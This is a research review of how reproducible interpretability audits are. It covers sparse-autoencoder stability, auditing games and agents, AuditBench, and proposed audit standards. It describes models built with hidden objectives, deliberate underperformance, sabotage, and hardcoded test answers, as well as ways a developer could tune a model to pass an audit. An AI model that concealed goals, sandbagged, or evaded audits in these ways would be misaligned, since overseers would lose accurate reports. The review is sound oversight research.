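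An SAE gave a more promising lead. The researchers summed each latent's activations at the start of the assistant's turn over many prompts and examined the top 20. One fired where the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places or recommending films. The SAE had not been trained on the documents. But on ordinary text the latent fired mostly on technical and scientific content such as chemistry, so its usual label would have given an auditor little reason to look at it. No teams audited the rebuilt model, and the researchers say they don't know whether the latent would have led a team to the objective. They used a single published SAE, so the experiment can't show whether an SAE trained with another seed would have contained the latent.

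### Letting an agent repeat the audit

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposes language-model agents as a substitute, since any number of copies can start from the same state.

Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. On the model from the four-team game, it found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

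Anthropic does not report agreement, but we can calculate it from the success rates if the runs are independent. Two single agents would both succeed or both fail 77 percent of the time, compared with only 51 percent for two pooled audits. Pooling is the better procedure but produces less agreement, as with the rare feature.

Pooling helped less than it would have if single runs were independent and one success were enough. Under those conditions, only four agents would be needed to succeed 43 percent of the time. Agents that fixate on the same wrong hypothesis contribute little new information, and the combining agent can overlook a correct finding. Adding auditors with the same habits therefore helps less than the formula for independent dictionaries suggests.

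Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning this game. But the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### What AuditBench adds

*AuditBench* has many more targets, with 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from documents describing it or from conversations demonstrating it, and combined each method with two kinds of training the model not to confess.

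The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The success rate rose to 58.0 percent with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a second model writes many text fragments for the target to continue. SAEs provided little benefit overall. The agent received latents from a published dictionary, computed on 50 fixed prompts, after a language model had removed incoherent groups.

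SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, they surfaced features about governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed these up with questions about policy. The table gives the success counts and the agreement between pairs of runs, calculated from those counts. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Prefilling forces the target model's reply to begin with chosen words, which in this case were written by a second model.

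| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs (of 16) | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 87.5% |
| SAE | 8 | 46.7% |
| Activation oracle | 14 | 76.7% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 15 | 87.5% |

The worst and best tools have identical agreement. These figures also overstate agreement, because two failed runs count as agreeing even if their lists of guesses have nothing in common. The SAE result is weaker evidence than it looks, because this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, including to choose the filter for the SAE's output.

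Auditors with similar overall success rates can still give a developer different lists of problems. The researchers gave some agents summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated tool that probes models in many scenarios. Those agents succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs, close to the 35.5 percent for agents with chat alone. But they found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, and concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60.

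The agents also found it easier to get evidence from an SAE than to act on it. On a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to software tests, the SAE produced latents about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A stronger investigator might have done better with the same latents.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest type but lowered it on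 both types with the stronger training. This may explain why interpretability was so useful in the four-team game, whose model had also learned from documents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes it is unclear whether such gains carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

### The same miss three times

Agents in these experiments choose their own steps, so their runs share instructions and tools but not a fixed analysis. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, came closer to a fixed procedure, though they audited small models that predict outcomes after a stroke. They planted one flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, in each of 24 models and added 8 clean models. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times with a standard prompt. It could query each audited model for predictions but could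 not see that model's weights. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports before the first run, and a program applied them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 80 to 99 percent. The interval allows for the fact that three runs on one model are not independent. It uses an effective number of runs:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

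where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per model and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. If the 72 runs were independent, the interval would start at about 88 percent. A lower limit of 80 percent is what 24 effective runs would give, which means that ρ is about 1. The three misses must then have been three runs on the same model.

The auditor's results were therefore almost perfectly repeatable, but repeating the audit did not help in the one case where the auditor failed. Anthropic found a similar pattern with an agent that builds tests for specified behaviours. The agent succeeded in 88 percent of runs, and its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. A second run by the same auditor is a poor check on the first when both tend to miss the same things.

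GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems other than the planted flaw. A program could check 1,089 of them against the model's average behaviour, and 60 percent failed.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have given several independent teams the same written interpretability procedure and the same language model, then compared their verdicts. The closest experiments each lack an essential part of this design.

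Some audit experiments have only one auditing team. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. It classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. Linear probes had correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also gave false positives on harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had planted. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including those in a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

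*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also used a single auditor, but its results can be compared with those of an automated agent that judged the same conversations. The person correctly identified three saboteurs and two benign models. The agent's summary report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it condensed about 2,100 conversations into one report. Two auditors can therefore disagree about the same evidence because they summarise it differently.

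Shared tools and instructions don't remove differences between auditors. *DECODE* (2026) describes experts who used the same software to judge feature labels. One read the activating text first and turned to the suggested labels when the text was unclear, while another read the suggestions first and then searched the text for them. To prevent this difference, a written procedure would have to specify even the order of reading.

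In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven language models applied one codebook to the same 186 claims from interpretability papers. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had also done the study's main annotation, in which it rated 53.5 percent of claims as overclaiming. When the same model applied the same codebook again through an automated pipeline with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9 percent, 11.6 points lower.

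Government institutes already have a framework for joint tests. The US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a first exercise on one foundation model, described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). These exercises have tested model behaviour, but the same institutes could run an interlaboratory study of interpretability.

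| Experiment | Independent auditors | Shared procedure | Examined a language model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-team game | Four teams | No, and access differed | Yes |
| Anthropic's investigator, *AuditBench* | Repeated runs of one agent | Same instructions, free choice of steps | Yes, with some tools |
| Liu and Yang | Three runs of one model | Yes | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team | No | Yes |
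| *Causality is Key* | Seven language models | Yes | No, it assessed papers |

Repeated runs of one agent measure something close to repeatability. They leave out the variation between teams, which was three quarters of the total in the invented example. In *AuditBench*, every agent with the SAE tool read latents from the same published dictionary, so the agreement figures also exclude the variation from training a new dictionary. Nobody has yet measured how much either source of variation contributes to disagreement over the verdict of an SAE-based audit.

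## Can training methods make dictionaries repeatable, and at what cost?

If retraining a dictionary can change an audit's verdict, one remedy is a training method that produces nearly the same dictionary every time. Changing the sparsity rule may help. On GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK dictionaries, but they reconstructed activations less well. Researchers have proposed other methods that aim to improve stability without worsening reconstruction. Some of the reported gains are smaller than they look, because the runs began from the same dictionary or because most of the latents died.

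### Tying directions to the data

An ordinary SAE can point a latent in any direction, including directions that no activation comes near. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, blame this freedom for the differences between runs. In their archetypal SAEs, each latent's direction must be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they first sort the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres instead. The dictionary is then

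D = WC + Λ

where C holds the centres, each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a correction of limited size. Training adjusts only W and Λ.

On the image model DINOv2, the mean cosine between matched latents rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 percent. Repeatability seems to have improved with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

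Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation. Each latent starts exactly on one cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres, so any two runs start with identical dictionaries. The final score therefore mostly measures how far they drift apart during training. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs start far apart and move together.

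In a test for stabilisation on Pythia-160M, each archetypal run started from its own random weights. The average distance (1 minus the cosine) from a latent to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK runs reached 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

They also gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared starting point. The table converts their distances to mean matched cosines.

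| Method | DINOv2: cosine | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

With the same start, ordinary TopK agreed more than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed activations better.

Brzozowski and Chung also object to the metric, cosine similarity. It measures angles from the origin, so if all activations lie far from the origin in roughly one direction, any two get a high score. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but centring them by subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. On Pythia, different cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 before centring and almost zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised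 their data, which would solve the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. It is unclear whether this affected the published scores. The objection about the starting point is stronger, because the results in the table come from centred data.

These experiments are small, covering one class of images (rabbits) for DINOv2 and one layer of Pythia, with no search for better settings. But other teams have also had trouble with the method. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, and *Beyond SAEs* leaves out its results for the method because they were too unstable to report. The method may have other merits. Fel and colleagues found that single latents identified objects in collages with 94 percent accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81 percent for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung take no position on such benefits.

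Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the encoder and decoder together. They noticed that the inner product of a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction tends to be near 1 or 0, and that the latents near 0 are mostly uninterpretable. Their method fixes the product at 1 for every latent. They report better agreement across seeds, better reconstruction and almost no dead latents, with no new hyperparameter to tune.

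### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict matching test, which compares both encoder and direction, rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

The penalty left most of the dictionary's latents dead. With 40 active latents per token, 16,384 latents were alive without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than their share of the live latents, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. Training an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they did not do so.

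The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for changing the model's behaviour. Amplifying a latent had the expected effect in 13.0 percent of trials, up from 6.3 percent. But 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid label, and the researchers excluded them. Counting them as failures would lower the rate from 13.0 to 8.0 percent.

### Training several SAEs to agree

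Another approach puts agreement into the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs side by side and add

penalty = α × average over pairs of SAEs of (1 − mean best-match cosine)

They also restart any SAE that has too many inactive latents early in training. They call the combination mutual feature regularisation.

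The effect on reconstruction depended on sparsity. In five SAEs trained together on GPT-2, the method lowered the error by 17.5 percent at 6 active latents per token but raised it by 8.6 percent at 30. (The paper gives 21 and 8 percent because it divides by the new error instead of the old one.) None of these SAEs was good enough for an audit, because GPT-2's loss rose from 3.12 with its own activations to more than 9 with any of the reconstructions.

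The larger problem for auditors is that SAEs trained to agree don't provide independent evidence. Finding a feature in all five is weaker evidence than finding it in five separate runs, because the penalty made the SAEs more similar. Two auditors could each train a separate group of SAEs, but the study didn't compare separate groups.

### Putting latents in order

The ordered SAE of Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, takes the idea of a Matryoshka SAE further. A Matryoshka SAE has a handful of nested dictionaries, while an ordered SAE treats every latent as the end of one:

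L = Σ p(m) ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and p(m) is the weight given to length m. The most useful latents should therefore come first. If the data have a unique sparse description, the best solution under this loss has the true features in order of frequency.

On Gemma 2 2B, the order was quite reproducible. When latents were matched across seeds, the rank correlation between their positions was almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for a Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups. But the latents themselves agreed less well across seeds overall than those of Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was slightly worse. The early latents were more stable than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen sizes, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents.

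A fixed order makes latents easier to look up, but matching already does this. For an audit, a fixed order helps only if it also makes the features more reproducible, and on Gemma it did so only for the most prominent features.

### Solving for each activation's code

The encoder may cause some of the instability. It computes each latent's value regardless of which other latents are active. In the earlier toy example, it returned 0.8 for two concepts whose true strength was 2. Training then adjusts the directions using wrong values.

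*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, searches for the best code for each activation separately, by choosing the non-negative values a that minimise

½ ‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

For the toy activation, with λ = 0.1 and no offset, each of the two latents gets a value of 1.75. A further step keeps these latents but drops the penalty, which corrects both values to 2. ConSDL then updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty on latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

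Over 36 set-ups on four small image and language models, ConSDL had a mean matched cosine of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.78 between matched latents' values. These were 17.6 and 35.9 percent above the average of six kinds of SAE, but 1.9 and 13.3 percent above the best SAE on each measure, so the main improvement is in when latents fire. Explained variance was similar to that of the other SAEs. The comparison slightly favours ConSDL, because the researchers chose its sparsity penalty partly by its consistency score. They did the same for ReLU, but TopK has no such penalty.

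These gains require more computing time. For a dictionary of 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training took about 10 times as long per token as for TopK, and computing the latent values afterwards took about 22 times as long. Neither figure includes the time needed to run the language model. An auditor would have to compute latent values for every transcript, so the second slowdown would recur each time. Nobody knows whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

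One of the study's controls shows that choosing a dictionary by its consistency score alone can favour a more redundant one. On CLIP, leaving out the penalty on similar latents raised the matched cosine from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others, compared with one in the full method.

### Pooling separate runs

Instead of forcing each run to find the same features, auditors can combine what several runs have found. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the simplest way, which is to train J SAEs from different starting weights and average their reconstructions:

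x̂ = (1/J) Σ x̂ⱼ

Averaging the reconstructions from J runs partly cancels the errors that differ between them. The result is equivalent to one dictionary with J times as many latents, each contributing 1/J as much. It keeps features that only one run found, but also many copies of the common ones, all of which someone has to review.

Gerasimov and colleagues combine features from several runs into a dictionary of the original size. They add each latent to a pool unless the pool already contains a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, then build the new dictionary from the features that reappear most often. These dictionaries explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

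Only a few runs are necessary. The team tried pools from 4, 10 and 96 runs, and even with four, most of the selected features had a high probability of reappearing. This is expected because a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.05 has only a 14 percent chance of appearing in at least one of the other three runs. Larger pools removed more of the remaining unstable features.

The pooled dictionary also did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests. Its label score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary dictionary, and its score for predicting properties of text from one latent was 0.673, compared with 0.656. It scored slightly lower on two tests that involve removing latents. Going by Chanin's noise estimates for a Gemma dictionary, only the difference in label scores is clearly larger than chance would produce.

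The same team tried a loss that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This could reduce instability, but it substantially lowered explained variance. Pooling is the better choice for an auditor who can do four training runs. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often the pooled features reappear in ordinary runs, so whether two separately built pools would agree remains untested.

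### Sharing a seed or a dictionary

Auditors could all use one published dictionary instead of training their own, or they could train identical dictionaries by fixing the seed and every other setting. Any disagreement would then come from the labels, the tests or the auditors' judgement, which would make it easier to trace. But the second auditor's dictionary, being identical to the first, would add no evidence about the model.

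Sharing only the seed can inflate agreement, as it probably did with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections, starting from the same seed. The order of the latents matched almost perfectly, and matched latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8. This is probably because the later latents had hardly moved from their starting positions.

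### When runs agree on the wrong features

In artificial data, where researchers know the true features, more reproducible dictionaries tend to be more accurate. In *Beyond SAEs*, agreement across seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true latent values. Song and colleagues also found that their consistency score tracked recovery of the true features. These results come from comparing whole dictionaries across easy and hard problems, so they don't establish that any particular reproducible feature is real.

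The link between repeatability and correctness is weaker for single features. In their work on joint training, Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on data with 512 known features. They found a correlation of 0.625 between a latent's similarity to its match in another run and its similarity to a true feature. Some runs contained about 15 latents that were very similar across SAEs but unlike any true feature. These latents seldom fired, so checking for inactivity could catch this error.

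Ranking methods by agreement can give the wrong order. In artificial data from Wang and colleagues, two ordinary SAEs had a mean matched cosine of 0.57 with each other and 0.48 with the true features, so they shared some of their mistakes. Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups agreed less with each other, at 0.54, but matched the true features slightly better, at 0.50.

Language models have no known true features to check a dictionary against, but feature absorption and too few active latents could lead every run to the same errors there too.

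Latents can also share a direction without representing the same feature. To check the ablation test, Li copied image SAEs and shuffled the encoder weights among the latents, which left every direction unchanged. Each latent and its copy had a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but they fired on different parts of the images. No pair passed the ablation test, which requires both latents to have nearly the same effect when removed.

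Song and colleagues' warning that consistency cannot replace faithfulness therefore applies to every method here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds along with the shares of dead and duplicate latents, and then testing what each important feature does. For a latent labelled "concealing information", removing it should reduce concealment (necessity), activating it alone should produce concealment (sufficiency), and its effects should be limited to the labelled concept (specificity). A latent that appears in every run could still fail all three tests, and the tests can't reveal a feature that every run missed.

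### Rare features in a filtered dictionary

Keeping only recurring features makes a dictionary more repeatable, partly by removing the features auditors would disagree about. Suppose an auditor trains ten dictionaries and keeps the features that appear in at least five. If the runs are independent, the chances that a feature is kept are as follows.

| Reappearance probability | Appears in at least one run | Passes the filter |
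|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.30 | 97% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 40% | Under 0.01% |

The filter hardly affects common features, but it cuts the chance of having the middle feature from 97 percent to 15 percent. Two auditors who used the filter would nearly always agree that the last feature was absent, even if the model had it.

Other methods also tend to favour common features. The weight penalty removes latents that contribute little, and Jedryszek and Crook warn that the many dead latents make this method less suitable where coverage matters. Ordered SAEs are least stable in their later latents, which should hold the rarer features. In an archetypal SAE, a rare concept may be lost in a cluster centre dominated by more common ones.

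ConSDL recovered rare features in artificial datasets where some features were much more common than others. But even in the largest and most uneven of these datasets, the rarest feature occurred in about one example in 2,000, by a rough calculation. The features an auditor looks for could be far rarer than that in ordinary text.

An auditor could search the whole pool without discarding any features and report, next to each one, how many runs contained it. A feature found in one run out of ten would count as a lead to test on the model. This takes more work, since the pool is larger than any single dictionary.

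## Could a standard specify a procedure that gives two auditors the same verdict?

Auditors still have many choices to make even with retraining and pooling. A written standard could fix some of them, such as the seed, the number of dictionaries or the size of effect that counts as a finding. It could instead leave the method open and set conditions for the auditor or the report. Current rules mostly specify who must test a model and how good the tests must be, and let the tester choose the method.

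### What current rules ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is among the most detailed sets of rules. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Code asks these providers to run model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes reproducibility. It defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent model evaluation results using the same input data, computational techniques, code" and evaluation conditions.

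This is close to what measurement scientists call repeatability. An SAE audit could easily meet the definition, because a second team that loads the first team's dictionary and runs its code will get the same latent values. Samwald and colleagues also mention a harder test, "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions and in different environments". But they give this as one of several examples of how a company might show that its results are accurate, so the company may choose another, such as a large sample.

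Under the Code, a company may submit interpretability evidence, such as results from an SAE, but doesn't have to. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and model organisms (models with planted behaviours). None of the examples is a method for reading a model's internals. However, evaluators should get access to activations and gradients "as appropriate", and the chapter lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of risk.

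In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are voluntary and no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

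The accord also doesn't define an auditor's qualifications or independence, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules, but Mascellino's account of the two-page accord contains no such definition either. The external auditor judges whether a company's controls work, so interpretability would be involved only if the company used it as a control or the auditor chose to use it.

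More general standards cover parts of the problem. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories in any field to validate their methods, evaluate the uncertainty of their results and, where possible, compare those results with other laboratories'. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods for explaining AI systems and the purposes they serve. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations document their tests and explain and validate their models, but it is voluntary and prescribes no particular method. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring.

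A standard for interpretability audits would therefore have to start almost from scratch. There are at least five ways to write one.

### One dictionary for everyone

The strictest procedure would fix everything, from the seed and the training text to the snippets given to the explainer model to label a latent. Auditors would share the finished dictionary as a file, because retraining from the same seed on different hardware can produce a slightly different one.

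All auditors would then get the same latent values for the same text, but they might still reach different verdicts, as the *AuditBench* agents did with a shared dictionary. To prevent this, the standard would have to specify which latents to examine, how to follow them up and what result counts as a finding. The audit would then amount to a computer program, so a second auditor could confirm that the first had run it honestly but would learn nothing new about the model.

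This design takes little compute, since each model needs only one dictionary, but every audit will miss any feature that dictionary lacks. If the developer trains the dictionary, they could also train several and submit the one that makes the model look best. If a revealing feature has probability p of appearing in each dictionary, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n dictionaries lacks it is 1 − pⁿ.

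| Reappearance probability | One dictionary | Three to choose from | Ten to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 14% | 40% |

Most researchers would call a feature stable if it had a 0.95 probability of appearing in a dictionary trained with a random seed. Yet a developer who trains ten dictionaries with different seeds has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one without that feature. The standard could prevent developers from picking a favorable seed by drawing it at random after they have submitted the model's final weights.

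A random draw wouldn't stop a developer from running the known procedure in private, with other seeds, and adjusting the model until nothing suspicious appeared. The adjustment might remove the dangerous behaviour, or it might only move it to directions that the procedure tends to miss. There may be many such directions, since Boxo and colleagues could detect deception from many different ones. An unsafe model could therefore pass the audit, with every auditor agreeing on the result.

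### Counting only what recurs

Each auditor could instead train several dictionaries from different seeds and report only the features that appear in enough of them. Comparing the dictionaries takes fairly little compute. Song and colleagues matched two dictionaries of 65,536 latents in a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. Training takes most of the compute, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of dictionaries. Auditors might also run short of time, since Samwald and colleagues suggest a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations.

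Filtering of this kind makes auditors agree about features that almost always or almost never reappear, but it helps much less with features near the cut-off. If a feature passes one auditor's filter with probability q, two auditors with separate dictionaries disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). The table compares two filters that both require a feature to appear in at least half of the dictionaries.

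| Reappearance probability | Disagreement with 10 dictionaries each | Disagreement with 40 dictionaries each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 0.30 | 26% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 46% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 49% |
| 0.60 | 28% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4% | Under 1% |

Quadrupling the number of dictionaries narrows the range of features that auditors would dispute, but a feature at the cut-off still has an even chance of either verdict. Such cases would not be rare, since nearly 40 percent of features in the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues were neither stable nor unstable.

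In the top row, the auditors agree only because both discard the feature. The filter can also discard correct features that are more common if spare latents let different runs represent them differently.

A developer who only had to show high recurrence could comply by training a very small dictionary. Dictionaries of 15 latents matched very well across seeds, but failing to find a hidden objective among 15 latents would be weak evidence that the model has none. The standard would also have to set a minimum dictionary size, and the right size depends on the model and the concept.

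Repeated training has a better use, which is to measure how thorough a search was. Suppose an auditor searches k dictionaries and would recognise the feature in any of them. The search then has at least a 95 percent chance of finding any feature whose reappearance probability is at least

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This limit is 0.78 for two dictionaries, 0.45 for five, 0.26 for ten, and about 0.06 for 45. An auditor who found nothing in ten dictionaries could report that the search would probably have found a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.26 or more, but provides little evidence about rarer ones. Two auditors could both correctly report this, even if one later found the feature in an eleventh dictionary. The limit does not apply to features that every dictionary misses, for example because of feature absorption.

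A positive finding doesn't need to recur across dictionaries. If a latent appears in only one of ten dictionaries, but removing it reliably stops a model from concealing failed tests, the effect is a fact about the model.

### Judging a finding by its effect

A standard could build on this and define a finding by what happens when an auditor intervenes on the model. For example, auditors could report that a model internally recognises tests if removing some direction from its activations changes its behaviour on tests by a stated amount. Two auditors could then agree even if one found the direction with an SAE and the other with a probe.

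Whether two auditors reach the same verdict depends on the pass mark. In Kendiukhov's astronomy experiment, all 15 dictionaries restored at least 26 percent of the lost brightness estimate, so they would all have supported the same finding at a pass mark of 25 percent. At a pass mark of 50 percent, the three dictionaries that differed only in their seed would have disagreed: two would have passed, at 62.8 and 63.9 percent, and the third would have failed, at 45.5 percent.

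Those three results have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If errors of that size follow a normal distribution, a single audit has a 95 percent chance of landing on the correct side of the pass mark only when the true effect is at least about 17 points away from it. A standard with a pass mark of 50 percent would therefore need to treat anything from 33 to 67 percent as inconclusive. An estimate from three seeds is very rough, and these three showed the widest spread in the study. But any standard still needs some inconclusive range, because without one, auditors will give opposite verdicts on results that hardly differ.

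A standard could also define a finding by a subspace, a set of directions that the auditors treat as one unit. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 occupied much the same region in every run, so two auditors could agree on the region even if they disagreed about its axes. However, that region has about 500 of the model's 768 dimensions. A random direction would have a cosine similarity of about √(500/768), or 0.81, with the nearest direction in the subspace. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.7, so almost any direction would count as agreement. Subspaces could be useful for concepts with only a few dimensions, such as the days of the week, but nobody has tested them on a concept that an audit would look for.

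Effect tests require more computation than reading labels, because the auditor has to run the model many times with altered activations. The standard would also have to fix several choices together. In Mahale's study of circuits, agreeing only on the type of ablation hardly reduced the number of conflicting statements. Lan and colleagues suggest further checks, including testing an intervention on several kinds of prompt. For an SAE latent, they recommend measuring recall and then intervening to rule out absorption as the reason for any missed cases.

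An effect test can reject a correct finding, because removing one direction that carries information about deception may change nothing if the model has many others. The test can also miss a behaviour that none of the auditor's prompts triggers. A model that sabotages work only under rare conditions could pass every effect test on ordinary prompts, so a developer who chose the prompts could meet the standard with an unsafe model.

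### Testing the auditors

A standard could require testing the people or agents who carry out audits instead of specifying their method. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 often take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results with a known or agreed value. In an AI audit, the samples would be models with planted behaviours, mixed with clean models, as in auditing games.

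The EU Code judges evaluators mainly by their credentials. Samwald and colleagues list three indicative qualifications: a PhD or similar research experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. None of these shows how often a team finds hidden problems. But they also ask companies to keep a safety margin for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and proficiency tests could supply data on that accuracy.

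The tests would need many planted behaviours, because an auditor who finds all n of them has shown only, with 95 percent confidence, that their detection rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). The last column of the table gives the chance that two auditors with exactly that detection rate would agree about an unsafe model, if their misses were independent.

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Planted behaviours needed, with none missed | Agreement on an unsafe model |
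|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 80% | 14 | 68% |
| 90% | 29 | 82% |
| 95% | 59 | 90.5% |

*AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 different behaviours, so an auditor would have to find all 14 to demonstrate a success rate of 80 percent. An auditor who missed one would need a test with 22 behaviours. No current tool comes close to 80 percent, at least when used by the agent in *AuditBench*, which succeeded in 58 percent of runs with the best tool. Auditors would also have to show that they don't flag clean models. Clearing all 29 of 29 clean models would demonstrate a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent.

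Somebody also has to keep building new test models, since auditors can't take the same test twice. A shared programme might still be affordable. According to *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the EU chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so there may be few auditing teams too.

A harder problem is that skill with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise on their own. Even among planted behaviours, the *AuditBench* agent's success depended heavily on the planting method. An auditor could qualify on easier planted behaviours and then fail on a real model. The organiser would have to vary the planting methods and report results for each.

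Unlike a fixed procedure, this test can't be passed by a developer adjusting its own model, but the developer can still choose its auditor. If it secretly hires three qualified auditors, each with a detection rate of 80 percent, and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one of them misses the problem is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. The standard would therefore have to make auditors register each assignment before they begin. Desai describes another way to get a favourable report: agree on a narrow scope and let customers mistake the report for a broader endorsement.

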